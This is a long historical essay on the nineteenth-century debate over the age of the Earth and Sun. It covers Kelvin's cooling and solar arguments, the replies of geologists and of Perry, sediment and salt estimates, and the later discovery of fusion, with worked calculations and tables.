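He had done so ten years earlier, in an 1852 paper quoted by James. There he argued that the Earth must have been unfit for human life at some finite time in the past, and must become so again, unless operations "have been, or are to be performed" that are impossible under the known laws. That condition covers both the past and the future. If an unknown source might keep the Sun going in future, it might already have been at work. Kelvin excluded such a source in 1862 because, as Bahcall quotes him, no natural explanation "can be conceived" other than the meteoric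 one (by which he now meant Helmholtz's) and the chemical one. He had made the same argument in 1854, but with the continuing fall of meteors instead of contraction.

In 1897 Kelvin read out the whole passage, including the reservation, from a geology manual that had quoted it, and told his audience, "I said that in the sixties and I repeat it now." He was answering critics who thought that his later limits of 60 million and 30 million years contradicted those of 1862. The limits were consistent, since a Sun less than 30 million years old is also less than 500 million years old. But at the end of the address he discussed the Sun's past without allowing for an unknown source of heat. He said that if the Earth had solidified 50 million years ago, the Sun would have taken another 20 or 30 million years to become nearly as warm as it is today.

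### The slowing of the Earth's rotation

Kelvin's third argument gave a much looser limit. Immanuel Kant had pointed out in 1754 that tidal friction must gradually slow the Earth's rotation. Astronomers had little evidence of this until the 1850s, when John Couch Adams corrected an old calculation and found that the Moon seemed to be speeding up slightly more than gravity could explain. In 1866 Charles Delaunay suggested that the Earth's rotation, which astronomers used as their clock, was probably slowing. Adams, Kelvin and the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait then estimated that the Earth would fall 22 seconds behind a perfect clock in a century.

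The lag builds up gradually, so a loss of 22 seconds over a century means that the Earth turns about one part in 72 million more slowly at the end of the century than at the start. At that rate, it would have been turning twice as fast 7,200 million years (72 million centuries) ago.

A spinning globe of liquid bulges at the equator, and doubling its speed makes the force that causes the bulge four times as strong. Kelvin reasoned that if the Earth had solidified when it was spinning twice as fast as it does now, and had kept its shape, the sea would have drained towards the poles as the Earth slowed. The equator would have been left as dry land, 64.5 kilometres above the polar sea floors. Even if the Earth had solidified when it was spinning only 20 percent faster than now, which by the same rate was about 1,440 million years ago, he expected mostly land at the equator and probably no sea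 at all, whereas the real equator is mostly ocean. After allowing for the uncertainties, Kelvin concluded that the Earth was certainly not solid 5,000 million years ago and probably not solid 1,000 million years ago.

The first of these limits is correct, though not by much. The second is too low by a factor of more than four. Its weak point is the assumption that the Earth largely kept its old shape, which King rejected because solid rock gives way under slow stresses. Other physicists used similar reasoning to set much tighter limits. Scientific American's *Estimates of Geologic Time* reports that George Darwin, Charles Darwin's son, used tidal friction to date the Moon's separation from the Earth to 57 million years ago, while Tait used tides and the Sun's loss of heat to allow geologists 10 million years.

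### Two wrong models that agreed

In 1893 King treated the close match between his estimate of the Earth's age and Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age as evidence for a young Earth. Agreement between independent methods is normally good evidence. If Kelvin had only used a bad value for the melting point of rock, that error would not have affected his estimate for the Sun. How strongly the agreement supports both estimates depends on what they have in common.

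| | Earth | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Event dated | A solid surface forms | The Sun begins to shine |
| Main measurements | Temperature gradient, diffusivity and melting point of rock | Mass, radius and output of heat |
| How heat reaches the surface | Conduction only | Currents of hot fluid |
| Supposed source of heat | Heat left from the Earth's formation | Gravity, as matter falls together |
| Main thing missing | Convection in solid rock | Nuclear fusion |

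The measurements were almost unrelated, and Kelvin made opposite assumptions about how heat moves in the Sun and in the Earth. He insisted that the Sun was fluid, because conduction through a solid Sun could not keep its surface glowing for more than a few hours.

The two calculations shared a premise about energy. In his 1862 paper on the Earth, Kelvin called it "quite certain" that the solar system's total store of energy had been greater at all past times than it is now. This is true even with fusion, which also uses up stored energy. But to calculate either age, he also had to assume that physicists already knew of every source in that store. The agreement between the two ages could not test this assumption, because the Earth and the Sun might both contain unknown sources. King's result was not independent of Kelvin either, because King took the Earth's rigidity partly from Kelvin's work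 on the tides.

The shared premise ruined the estimate for the Sun, but the estimate for the Earth failed mainly because heat moves through the mantle by convection. Two different mistakes therefore led to similar numbers, largely by chance. The coincidence was less remarkable than it looked, because both mistakes made the estimates too low. A body with an extra source of heat, or an extra way of bringing heat up from its interior, can look young for a very long time. Kelvin had also lowered his upper limit for the Earth from 400 million years and his figures for the Sun from as much as 100 million. Such large changes made it easier for the two estimates to end up close together.

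The agreement's one real effect on the dispute was that anyone who corrected the calculation for the Earth still had to explain what had kept the Sun shining.

### Chamberlin's reply

The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin replied at length to Kelvin's 1897 address in *Lord Kelvin's Address on the Age of the Earth* (1899). He thanked Kelvin for restraining geologists who had allowed themselves unlimited time. He then examined the address for assumptions and warned against "an elaborate and elegant mathematical process built upon unfortified premises".

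Chamberlin first questioned Kelvin's assumption that the Earth started with a white-hot liquid surface. Kelvin had called this a "very sure assumption", and Chamberlin complained that he had not considered any alternative. Both men thought that the Earth had formed from meteorites falling together. Whether it melted would depend on how often they fell. If they all came at once, the impacts would have melted everything, but if they came as infrequently as they do today, the heat of each would have escaped into space before the next arrived. Nobody had calculated the rate. Chamberlin thought that a swarm of bodies in orbit round the Sun, perhaps spread out like the particles in Saturn's rings, would probably gather slowly.

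Chamberlin argued that an Earth that started cold would have kept energy in reserve, so a cold start did not have to mean a younger Earth. Metal and rock would have been mixed together at first, and the metal would have released heat as it slowly sank towards the centre. The astronomer Forest Ray Moulton calculated for him, in a simplified case, that separating them completely would warm the whole Earth by more than 3,000 degrees Celsius. The rising and sinking would also bring hot material towards the surface, in "a species of slow convection". Chamberlin did not claim to have proved any of this, and most geologists now think that the early Earth was largely molten, as Kelvin assumed. But Chamberlin was right that Kelvin had not excluded other starting points, and slow convection was a good guess.

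He was just as sceptical of the argument from tides. Nobody knew when the Moon had formed, or therefore when it had begun to slow the Earth's rotation. Shallow-water deposits in the Arctic also showed that the sea there had stood close to its present level many times since the Palaeozoic. Either the Earth's spin had not changed much, or the Earth had changed shape to match it, in which case Kelvin's argument failed.

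Chamberlin's most important objection was about the Sun. When Kelvin said that the Sun had not been ready 50 million years ago, he made what Chamberlin called "an unqualified assumption of the completeness" of Helmholtz's theory. Chamberlin asked whether anyone knew enough about matter at the centre of the Sun to rule out an unrecognised source of heat there. He suggested that atoms might well be complex structures and "the seats of enormous energies". The extraordinary conditions inside the Sun might set some of that energy free, a possibility he thought no careful chemist would affirm or deny. He added that scientists had been fairly satisfied first with the chemical theory and then with the meteoric theory, and that Helmholtz's contraction theory might be replaced too.

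Even if contraction was the Sun's only source of heat, a supply that would last 18 million years at the present rate implies an age of 18 million years only if the Sun has always shone as it does now. A dimmer young Sun could have spread the same heat over a much longer time, and the Earth might still have been warm enough for life if its air had contained more carbon dioxide. Chamberlin also cited one estimate of 4 to 6 million years and another that raised the total supply to 32 million years' worth by allowing for a dense centre.

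Chamberlin had no measurement of the energy in atoms and no rival age for the Sun, so a physicist in 1899 could fairly have called his suggestion speculation. But it deserved more attention than the general objection that some unknown cause might invalidate any limit. Chamberlin named atoms as a possible source of the energy, nobody had studied matter under the conditions inside the Sun, and two earlier theories of the Sun's heat had already failed.

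### Fusion

After the 1903 discovery that radium gives off heat, several scientists proposed that radioactivity powers the Sun. Bahcall explains that this did not work because the Sun is mostly hydrogen and contains little radioactive material. A star's energy output also depends strongly on its internal temperature, whereas the rate of radioactive decay does not.

The right answer came from weighing atoms. Albert Einstein had shown in 1905 that a small mass is equivalent to an enormous amount of energy, according to $E = mc^2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. In 1920 Francis Aston found that four hydrogen nuclei are slightly heavier than one helium nucleus. Arthur Eddington, a British astrophysicist, saw in the same year what this could mean for the Sun. If hydrogen turns into helium, about 0.7 percent of its mass becomes energy, and for a Sun made entirely of hydrogen

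$$t \sim \frac{0.007\,Mc^2}{L} \approx 100\ \text{billion years}$$

This is more than 3,000 times the figure for contraction, with the same mass and the same output.

Eddington had found enough energy but could not say how the Sun released it. Hydrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, and in classical physics they would never get close enough to fuse. In 1928 George Gamow used quantum mechanics to show that they occasionally do. In a 1939 paper, Hans Bethe worked out the two main sets of reactions by which stars turn hydrogen into helium. He used them to estimate the temperature at the Sun's centre and came within 20 percent of the modern value of about 16 million degrees. The contraction that Helmholtz and Kelvin proposed is also part of this theory, since it heated the young Sun until fusion could begin.

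Light from the Sun's centre takes about ten million years to get out, so astronomers can learn little from it about the reactions there. Fusion also produces neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. In 1964 Bahcall and Raymond Davis proposed catching a few of them in 100,000 gallons of cleaning fluid, where a neutrino will occasionally turn a chlorine atom into radioactive argon. They expected only a few argon atoms a week. When Davis announced his first results in 1968, he had found fewer neutrinos than Bahcall predicted. Four later experiments, in Japan, Russia and Italy, also detected too few solar neutrinos.

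The shortfall came from an error in the theory of neutrinos. Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo had suggested in 1969 that some neutrinos change on the way to the Earth into a type that Davis's tank could not detect, and measurements at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada confirmed the change in 2001 and 2002. Bahcall thought the theory of the Sun was right this time, because the neutrinos had the energies it predicted. The number of neutrinos also depends on roughly the 25th power of the Sun's central temperature, so even a threefold shortfall would mean an error of only a few percent in the temperature.

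## Field observation: what rocks, rivers and fossils seemed to require

Kelvin calculated his ages without the evidence geologists knew best: the rock beds they had mapped, the rivers that wear land away, and the fossils. Rivers and waves break old rock into mud and sand, which settle under water and harden into new rock. Dividing the amount of rock worn away or built up by the rate of the process gives the time it took. The amounts were hard to measure, and the rates were much harder.

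### Darwin and the Weald

The best-known attempt, and one of the worst, was Charles Darwin's in the first edition of *On the Origin of Species*. The Weald is a broad valley in south-east England between two lines of chalk hills, the North and South Downs. Chalk and other rocks once arched over it in a dome, and Darwin wanted to know how long the sea had taken to cut the dome away. He put the distance across at 22 miles and the average thickness of the missing rock at 1,100 feet. He then assumed that waves would eat back a cliff 500 feet high by one inch in a century. A cliff of 1,100 feet has 2.2 times as much rock to remove for each inch, so

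$$t = \frac{22 \times 5{,}280 \times 12\ \text{inches}}{1\ \text{inch per century}} \times \frac{1{,}100}{500} \approx 3.07\ \text{million centuries}$$

or about 307 million years, which Darwin rounded to 300 million.

Darwin had no measurement to support his rate of an inch a century. He inferred that cliffs retreat slowly because the fallen rocks at their feet looked hardly worn. The geologist John Phillips preferred an inch a year, and thought most observers would find even that too slow for all but the toughest coasts. His rate reduces Darwin's estimate for the Weald to about 3 million years. Joseph Beete Jukes wrote in a students' manual of 1862 that Darwin's figure might be a hundred times too large, but was just as likely to be a hundred times too small, a range of 3 million to 30,000 million years. Thomson quoted both men against the uniformitarians in *Of Geological Dynamics* (1869).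 According to Burchfield, modern dating puts the origin of the Weald at about 135 million years ago, less than half Darwin's figure.

Darwin backed down quickly. The *Saturday Review* attacked the calculation on 24 December 1859, a month after the book came out. The second edition appeared two days later and suggested that an erosion rate of two or three inches a century might be safer, which would give 100 to 150 million years. By January he was writing of "those confounded millions of years", and he left the calculation out of the third edition in 1861. He also warned Lyell to be careful, saying he had burned his own fingers.

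Darwin had also assumed that the sea did nearly all the erosion and that fresh water could have added only a little. In later editions of *The Origin of Species*, he credited Ramsay, Jukes, Geikie and others with showing how much rain, frost and rivers wear away the land. His calculation therefore used a poorly known rate and, like Kelvin's, left out most of a mechanism, though the omission made his estimate too high rather than too low.

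### Natural selection and the shortage of time

Fleeming Jenkin, an engineer and Kelvin's business partner, used Kelvin's limit against natural selection in an 1867 review of the *Origin*. His main objection was that a single useful variation would disappear within a few generations as its owner's descendants bred with normal individuals, but he also argued that there had been too little time. He compared the Weald calculation to a method known among engineers as "guess at the half and multiply by two". He admitted that Kelvin's results were approximate and that some of the data might be quite wrong, but he thought no correction would give Darwin enough time.

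Jenkin had a figure for the time available, but nobody in 1867 could say how many years natural selection needed to turn one species into another. His claim that the time was far too short was therefore much less secure than it sounded.

Darwin took it seriously all the same. In 1869 he told Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, that Kelvin's views were "one of my sorest troubles", and in 1871 he compared Kelvin to "an odious spectre". Darwin's theory required a very long period of evolution before the Cambrian, when abundant fossils first appear. In the fifth edition of the *Origin*, he relied on James Croll, a self-taught Scottish physicist who accepted Kelvin's 100 million years and placed the start of the Cambrian 60 million years ago. In the sixth, he conceded that physical conditions had probably changed faster on the early Earth, which would have made species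 change faster too.

Darwin also wrote there that we do not know how fast species change, measured in years, and that many thinkers doubted that we know enough about "the constitution of the universe and of the interior of our globe" to date the Earth safely. The second reservation was sensible and turned out to be justified, but it did little to rebut Kelvin because Darwin did not say what might be wrong with the physics.

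Wallace willingly worked within Kelvin's limit. Croll had argued that when the Earth's orbit is most elongated, ice spreads over each hemisphere in turn, switching every 10,500 years. In an 1870 paper, Wallace reasoned that plants and animals forced to keep migrating would compete harder and evolve faster. The orbit had been unusually round for the last 60,000 years, so the slow change naturalists saw might be exceptional. He concluded that only about 24 million years had passed since the start of the Cambrian, which left three-quarters of Kelvin's 100 million for earlier life. Darwin replied that he had "not yet been able to digest" the shortened age of the Sun and Earth.

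### Huxley's mill and Kelvin's reply

In the 1867 conversation in which Ramsay accepted ten thousand million years, he defended himself by saying that he could no more judge the physicists' reasons than Kelvin could judge the geologists'. Kelvin replied that Ramsay could understand the physics perfectly well if he gave his mind to it. Two years later, in the anonymous review *Geological Time*, Tait attributed almost the same defence to an unnamed "great living geologist" and likened it to a trade union's treatment of non-members.

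Tait also argued, more convincingly, that geological methods could give only a minimum age and that a maximum had to come from physics. A bed of rock shows that at least some amount of time has passed, but sediment may have built up and worn away many times without leaving a trace. He thought the problem was that the geologists' minimum already exceeded the physicists' maximum.

Huxley answered Kelvin publicly for the geologists in February 1869, in *Geological Reform*, his presidential address to the Geological Society of London. He compared mathematics to a finely made mill, which will grind whatever you put into it but cannot get wheat flour out of pea pods. Kelvin's mathematics might be faultless, but the result could be no better than his assumptions. Burchfield considers this Huxley's strongest point by far and notes that Kelvin's opponents made little use of it until late in the century.

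Huxley did not make much use of it either, because he found no assumption about the Earth's interior or the Sun that was likely to be false. He did better with the tides, suggesting that ice building up at the poles might speed up the Earth's rotation enough to cancel tidal friction. Thomson replied in April that astronomers had observed the rotation slowing, so if ice was speeding the Earth up, the tides must be braking it harder than he had estimated. Ice would also come and go over millions of years, while tidal friction always slows the Earth down.

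Huxley asked whether anyone had ever denied that 100 million years might be enough for geology, but he also thought it made "all the difference" whether Kelvin meant 100 million or 400 million. Kelvin answered with several quotations, including Jukes's figure of 30,000 million years. Huxley made a larger concession when he said that biology "takes her time from geology", and that if the geological clock was wrong, naturalists would just have to suppose that species change faster. This delighted Kelvin, who said that his limit could not disprove evolution but seemed enough to disprove evolution by natural selection.

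Huxley had remarked that geologists were wise not to disturb their foundations when the first "passer-by" told them to. Thomson replied by asking whether the study of underground temperature was not part of geology. It was, and few geologists at the time could have checked his work.

### Counting sediment and salt

In 1860 Phillips had published a more careful estimate than Darwin's. He divided the total thickness of the sedimentary rocks by a rate of deposition based on the mud carried by the Ganges, assuming that the area receiving sediment was as large as the area losing it. The result was about 96 million years, and one possible correction would have reduced it to 38 million. Phillips put little trust in the exact figure, partly because the Ganges carries an unusually heavy load and partly because he did not believe that rates of erosion had stayed constant.

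A later estimate based on the thickness of sedimentary rock appears in the title piece of John Joly's *The Birth-Time of the World and Other Scientific Essays*, a lecture he gave in 1914 as a professor of geology in Dublin. Geologists had by then measured each set of beds where it was thickest, for a total of 335,000 feet, or more than 60 miles. Joly called the rate of deposition "the weakest link in the chain" and thought it was probably between two and six inches a century. At two inches the rocks would have taken 201 million years to form, at three inches 134 million, at four inches 100 million and at six inches 67 million. A geologist who already believed in 100 million years could get that figure by choosing four inches, and nobody could have shown that the choice was wrong.

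Joly's own method, first published in 1899, used salt. Rivers dissolve a little sodium from the land and carry it to the sea. Joly argued that other dissolved substances leave the water again but that nearly all the sodium stays. With the figures in his 1914 lecture,

$$t = \frac{14{,}130\ \text{million million tonnes in the sea}}{175\ \text{million tonnes added each year}} \approx 80.7\ \text{million years}$$

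and corrections raised this to a little over 90 million. In 1899 he had discussed seven effects that might lower the age and seven that might raise it, and settled on 80 to 90 million years.

Osmond Fisher, a clergyman and geophysicist, pointed out that sediments from as early as the Silurian, the second period after the Cambrian, contain about as much sodium as recent ones. He concluded that the sea had probably not grown much saltier since then. His objection was sound, because sodium leaves the sea in beds of rock salt, in water trapped between grains of sediment, and in reactions with the rock of the sea floor. Joly's division therefore gives roughly the time that sodium stays in the sea, which is much shorter than the age of the sea. His fourteen corrections did not make up for this loss of sodium, which he thought negligible.

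Joly made a third calculation from the total mass of sediment, which gave limits of 47 and 188 million years and a best estimate of 87 million. This method was not independent of the second, because he had worked out the total mass of sediment from the sodium in the sea, and so it repeated the second method's main error. All three methods also assumed that rivers had carried material to the sea at much the same average rate throughout geological time.

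### How 100 million years came to seem confirmed

In 1868 Geikie collected measurements of how fast rain and rivers lower the land. He found that they would level every continent within a few million years if no new land rose from the sea, which showed that many geologists had greatly underestimated the speed of erosion. This result did not give an age for the Earth, and Geikie took his figure of about 100 million years from Kelvin and Croll. Other writers then cited him for years as a geological authority for that figure. He did not publish his own calculation until 1892, when he got a range of 73 to 680 million years.

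Samuel Haughton, Joly's predecessor in Dublin, altered his result more openly. In 1878 he started from 177,200 feet of strata and Geikie's estimate that the land wears down by one foot in about 3,000 years. He assumed the sediment spreads over the whole sea floor, which is nearly three times the area of the land, so a foot of new rock would take 8,616 years to form. That implies about 1,500 million years up to the Miocene, a fairly late period. Haughton then divided this by ten without giving a reason and published 153 million years. Burchfield calls this "little short of a swindle" and thinks Haughton was largely trying to fit the accepted view of the Earth's age. Later writers repeated his figure for two decades without mentioning the division.

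Wallace used the same thickness and erosion rate in *Island Life*, published three years after Haughton's paper. He assumed that sediment settles in a coastal strip about 30 miles wide, where it would build up 19 times faster than the land wears down. This gave him 28 million years since the start of the Cambrian. His assumption about where sediment settles changed the result by a factor of more than 50.

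T. Mellard Reade, an architect and engineer, held out against Kelvin for longer. He calculated 526 million years in 1876 and 600 million in 1879. By 1893 he had lowered his estimate to 95 million since the start of the Cambrian, and he noted with pleasure that this agreed with Geikie's 100 million, which Geikie had taken from Kelvin. Reade had at least one good reason to change his mind. He had assumed that the ocean floor was the same sedimentary rock as the continents, and the *Challenger* expedition had shown otherwise.

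| Author and date | Period dated | Estimate in millions of years |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips, 1860 | All sedimentary rocks | 38 to 96 |
| Haughton, 1878 | Up to the Miocene | 153, after dividing by ten |
| Reade, 1879 | All sedimentary rocks | 600 |
| Wallace, about 1880 | Since the start of the Cambrian | 28 |
| Geikie, 1892 | All sedimentary rocks | 73 to 680 |
| Reade, 1893 | Since the start of the Cambrian | 95 |
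| Joly, 1899 | The oceans | 80 to 90 |
| Sollas, 1900 | All sedimentary rocks | 26 |

William Sollas, professor of geology at Oxford, tried in 1900 to reconcile the leading estimates. He raised Kelvin's latest figure from 24 million to 50 million years by choosing a different average for the geothermal gradient. He took 10 to 30 million years off Joly's estimate, arguing that rivers had supplied sodium faster in the past, and cut Geikie's from 100 million to 26 million by assuming that sediment piled up near river mouths. He had some argument for each change. In later work, he preferred 80 million years for the strata and 80 to 150 million for the sea.

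Authors could pull these estimates towards a respected number without being dishonest, although Haughton came close. Each calculation needed several quantities that nobody knew to within a factor of two or three, and its author had to stop adjusting them somewhere. An author who got 1,500 million years would suspect a mistake and recheck his assumptions, but he was less likely to check as hard if he got a result near 100 million. Reviewers then compared the final numbers and left out the assumptions. In the 1890s the American geologist Warren Upham was "much impressed and convinced" by how well the estimates agreed and by how they all fell within Kelvin's limit. But the agreement was weak evidence for 100 million years, because Kelvin's limit had helped to produce it.

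Another American, W. J. McGee, came closer to admitting how little anyone knew. Engineers build structures several times stronger than they expect to need, and McGee thought estimates of geological time needed a similar margin, which should grow rapidly for older rocks. In 1893 he put the Earth's age at 6 billion years but allowed for anything from 10 million to 5 trillion, a range that included the correct age and almost every other estimate anyone had proposed.

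### Geikie and Poulton against the shorter limit

Geologists who had accepted 100 million years refused to accept the 20 to 40 million that Kelvin allowed by 1897, let alone Tait's 10 million. Croll objected in 1877, more than twenty years before Chamberlin, that the Sun might have a source of heat that physicists could not conceive of.

Geikie told the British Association in 1892 that he could "hardly doubt" there was a flaw in the physical argument, though he did not claim to know where. He suspected that the physicists had made a false assumption or left something out. In the 1895 article *Geological Time*, he complained that they had treated the geological evidence as "of no account". By 1899 he was objecting more specifically that Kelvin's cooling Earth ought to have been more violent in the past, but he could find no sign of this in even the oldest sedimentary rocks.

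The zoologist Edward Poulton entered the dispute after Lord Salisbury, the former prime minister, used Kelvin's limit against natural selection in an 1894 address to the British Association. Poulton replied in 1896 that even the earliest known fossils belong to specialised animals, and that none of the main divisions of the animal kingdom begins within the fossil record. He also argued that natural selection changes simple organisms more slowly than complex ones. He concluded that evolution must have been under way for a very long time before the Cambrian. His evidence could not show where the physics failed, so he relied on Perry's recently published criticism for that. He also overstated the geologists' case by turning Geikie's wide range into an average of about 400 million years, which he called a minimum.

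The sediments alone could not have refuted Kelvin. To fit 335,000 feet of rock into 24 million years, sediment would have had to build up at about 17 inches a century, roughly three to eight times faster than Joly thought likely. But Wallace and Sollas had shown that a change in where the sediment settled could remove this discrepancy. The fossils suggested a long history but gave no rate.

Kelvin's calculation was much more precise than the field estimates, but this should have counted for less than it did, because his narrow range allowed only for uncertainty in the parameters. Rough field evidence could not improve his value for the melting point of rock, but it could make it more likely that he had left something out. Kelvin should have widened the range and re-examined his assumptions, but he kept narrowing the range instead.

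Geikie was therefore right to suspect a flaw, and he had specific evidence for one. Without that evidence, his suspicion would have deserved little weight, since Ramsay could have used it just as well to defend ten thousand million years. Geikie had much less reason to be content with 100 million years, a figure he owed to Kelvin. We now know that even the Cambrian began about 540 million years ago. In 1914 Joly was still defending a figure near 100 million, against radiometric ages up to fourteen times as great.

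Geology benefited greatly from being made to count years, and Geikie credited Kelvin for this while disputing his numbers. In 1862 Jukes told students that the time needed to wear down some old rocks was beyond human conception. Half a century later, Joly listed the yearly load of mud in nine rivers, from the Potomac to the Irrawaddy, and used thousands of chemical analyses of river water. The analyses showed that Europe loses about 25 percent more dissolved rock per square mile than North America, although its average height is less than half as great.

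## Recalculation: how a moving interior changes the answer

Kelvin's model Earth has scarcely begun to cool when its gradient falls to the observed value. The gradient falls only because the cooled outer layer thickens. With his diffusivity, the turkey rule gives a cooling depth of 61 kilometres after 100 million years. The cooling fades gradually below that, and American Scientist puts the whole layer that conduction can draw heat from in that time at about 100 kilometres. The total heat lost by then is the same as if the top 69 kilometres, about 3 percent of the planet, had cooled completely and everything deeper had not cooled at all.

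### The heat in the whole Earth

Kelvin himself had worked out how much heat the rest of the Earth could supply. His 1865 attack on the uniformitarians, which ruled out 20 billion years of heat loss at the present rate, relied on a short calculation in an appendix. He took an average conductivity for rock and a temperature rise of 1 degree Celsius for every 30 metres of depth, which together imply that each square centimetre of the Earth's surface loses about 53 calories a year.

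The volume of a sphere is its surface area times a third of its radius, so each square centimetre of surface has, in effect, a column of rock 2,000 kilometres long to draw on. Thomson assumed that a cubic centimetre of rock gives up half a calorie for each degree it cools. The column contains 200 million cubic centimetres and so gives up 100 million calories per degree. The Earth as a whole therefore cools at

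$$\frac{53}{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 5.3\times10^{-7}\ \text{degrees a year}$$

or one degree in about 1.9 million years.

At the present rate of heat loss, the Earth would cool by more than 10,000 degrees over 20 billion years, which is why Kelvin could reject an unchanging crust. Over 4.54 billion years, it would cool by only about 2,400 degrees. An Earth that started at the 3,871 degrees Kelvin assumed could sustain the present loss for about 7 billion years, and one that started at 2,000 degrees could sustain it for nearly 4 billion. These times are overestimates, because a hotter young Earth would have lost heat faster, but they are roughly ten to twenty times the 400 million years Kelvin allowed in 1862.

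Conservation of energy and the measured loss of heat therefore never ruled out an Earth billions of years old. Kelvin got a much lower limit only by also assuming that the deep heat could not reach the surface in time. Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, divides the Earth's heat content by its heat output using current figures and gets around 10 billion years. He thinks this calculation would have been perfectly reasonable for Kelvin to make. Kelvin did make a very similar one for the Sun.

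### Perry's model

John Perry, an engineer from the north of Ireland, had been Kelvin's assistant in Glasgow before teaching in Tokyo and London. According to Burchfield, he still thought in 1890 that Kelvin's cooling argument was perfectly sound. He reexamined it after reading Lord Salisbury's 1894 address, because he thought Salisbury had used Kelvin's results to dismiss the best evidence in geology and biology.

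Perry proposed that heat might move much more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface. In the simplest version, a thin solid lid covers an interior so well stirred that it is all at one temperature. Let $L$ be the thickness of the lid, $R$ the Earth's radius, and $T$ the temperature difference between the interior and the cooler surface. Let $k$ be the conductivity of the rock and $c$ its heat capacity per unit volume, so the diffusivity is $\kappa = k/c$.

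The temperature rises evenly through the lid, so the gradient is $T/L$, and heat leaves the whole surface at a rate of $4\pi R^2 kT/L$. The Earth's store of heat is $\tfrac{4}{3}\pi R^3 cT$. Setting the loss equal to the fall in the store gives

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -\frac{3\kappa}{RL}\,T$$

This is exponential decay. If the interior starts at $T_0$, then

$$T = T_0\,e^{-t/\tau} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \tau = \frac{RL}{3\kappa}$$

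where the time constant $\tau$ is the time in which the interior's temperature falls to about 37 percent of its starting value. Dividing by $L$ gives the gradient, $G$, and rearranging gives the age:

$$t = \frac{RL}{3\kappa}\,\ln\frac{T_0}{GL}$$

For a lid 50 kilometres thick and Kelvin's diffusivity, the time constant is about 2.9 billion years. Kelvin's starting temperature of 3,871 degrees gives an initial gradient of 77 degrees per kilometre. The gradient takes about 2.2 billion years to fall to 36 degrees per kilometre, which Kelvin took as the present average. This is 22 times the age he calculated from the same three measurements.

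The gradient lasts so much longer because, as in the bottle of cider, the cold layer does not thicken. The gradient therefore falls only as fast as the entire planet cools.

The next table uses the formula with Kelvin's gradient and diffusivity throughout.

| Lid | Age in millions of years, starting at 3,871°C | Age in millions of years, starting at 2,000°C |
|---|---|---|
| No stirring (Kelvin's model) | 98 | 26 |
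| 20 kilometres | 1,900 | 1,150 |
| 50 kilometres | 2,150 | 270 |
| 100 kilometres | 340 | None: the gradient is too gentle from the start |

A thicker lid slows the cooling but also makes the gradient gentler from the start, so the age depends considerably on the thickness. With Kelvin's starting temperature and gradient, no fixed lid gives an age of more than about 2.2 billion years. A gentler present gradient of 25 degrees per kilometre raises the age for a 50-kilometre lid to 3.2 billion years. A calculation in American Scientist, using modern values for the diffusivity and freezing point of mantle rock, shows that such a lid fits the measured gradients at any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

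The model is crude because it leaves out the heat that molten rock gives off as it freezes and any heat the Earth generates, both of which would lengthen the time. It also assumes perfect stirring, which brings deep heat up to the lid too easily. The even rise of temperature through the 50-kilometre lid takes at most about 70 million years to set up, which matters little over 2 billion. Perry replaced the perfect stirring with a solid interior that heat moves through unusually fast, a property he called high "quasi-diffusivity", and still got several billion years. In one example that Burchfield gives, Perry made the interior conduct ten times as well as the crust, which multiplied Kelvin's age by 56.

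### The exchange in Nature

Before publishing, Perry circulated his argument privately and asked Tait how to convince Kelvin. Tait agreed that the calculations would be correct if Perry could prove his conditions. But he objected that nobody had any data on the deep interior, so nobody could choose between Perry's Earth and Kelvin's, and he asked why Perry had brought mathematics into it. Perry answered that "Lord Kelvin's case is lost" once somebody shows that possible conditions inside the Earth would give an age many times Kelvin's limit.

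Kelvin had given a maximum age for the Earth, and a maximum has to hold for every interior that the evidence allows. To refute it, Perry only needed one such interior that gave a greater age. Tait's question would have been a good one if both men had been offering a best estimate.

Kelvin replied more politely than Tait had. He doubted that the interior could conduct heat as well as Perry supposed, but conceded that, considering underground heat alone, the upper limit might be 4,000 million years instead of 400 million. The higher figure is about 12 percent below the true age. He then relied on the Sun, which he thought still limited the Earth's age to a few score million years.

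*Nature* printed Perry's argument in January 1895, with some of the letters. Much of the debate that followed was about whether rock conducts better when it is hot, as Robert Weber's early experiments had seemed to show. In February, in his second contribution to the journal, *On the Age of the Earth*, Perry worked out how a sphere cools if conductivity and heat capacity both change with temperature but stay in proportion to each other. The electrical theorist Oliver Heaviside showed him that the equation becomes linear if temperature is replaced with a new variable, the integral of conductivity over temperature from the surface value to the local one. The new variable obeys Fourier's original equation. For a deep block like Kelvin's, the age is then Kelvin's figure multiplied by the square of the ratio of average conductivity to surface conductivity.

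Perry's example had both quantities rising by 50 percent of their surface values for every 100 degrees. At 4,000 degrees, rock would conduct 21 times as well as at the surface, and the average over the whole range would be 11 times. The age therefore goes up by a factor of 11 squared, or 121. The method in his January article would have used 21 squared, or 441, because it treated all the rock below a thin layer as if it were at the highest temperature. Kelvin had warned him about this in December, and he was right. (The digitised text of Kelvin's letter in Scientific American has 131, which must be a misprint for 121.)

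In his public reply of 7 March, Kelvin exploited such mistakes. He picked out a calculation in which Perry had multiplied together a conductivity, a specific heat and a density that were 30, 14½ and 3 times their surface values, and had arrived at 1,300 times Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. Kelvin put two exclamation marks after the result. He also gave his new evidence on the conductivity of hot rock and objected that Perry had made specific heat rise about five times too fast, but he did not mention movement inside the Earth.

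Perry had been ill and did not answer until 18 April. He wrote that his reasoning had never depended on Weber's results, which he had come across only while writing to Tait, and that none of his examples was meant to describe the real Earth. He had wanted to show that the upper limit from physics was more than a few hundred million years. He thought that physics alone could not give a correct age because so many different assumptions were possible.

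Perry then listed other ways heat might travel faster at depth. The interior might contain iron and other metals, which conduct well. Arthur Schuster, a physicist who had studied the daily variation of the Earth's magnetism, had concluded that the interior conducts electricity much better than the surface. The Earth might also be a honeycomb of solid rock with liquid in the gaps, and the moving liquid would carry heat. Kelvin's own account of how the Earth solidified had ended with lava trapped in a honeycomb. Perry also cited geologists who thought the Earth's crust was too folded for a planet that had cooled only in its top 120 miles.

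Perry was also unconvinced by King's test for hidden liquid layers, which King had applied only to Earths that started at a uniform temperature and conducted heat equally well throughout. Perry replied that the test would permit almost any great age if the young Earth had been hotter with depth, as a stirred liquid under pressure is, and its interior conducted heat better than its surface.

The measurements supported Kelvin on conductivity, since hot rock did not conduct heat better in the way that Perry's early examples required, but Kelvin did not answer the argument about convection.

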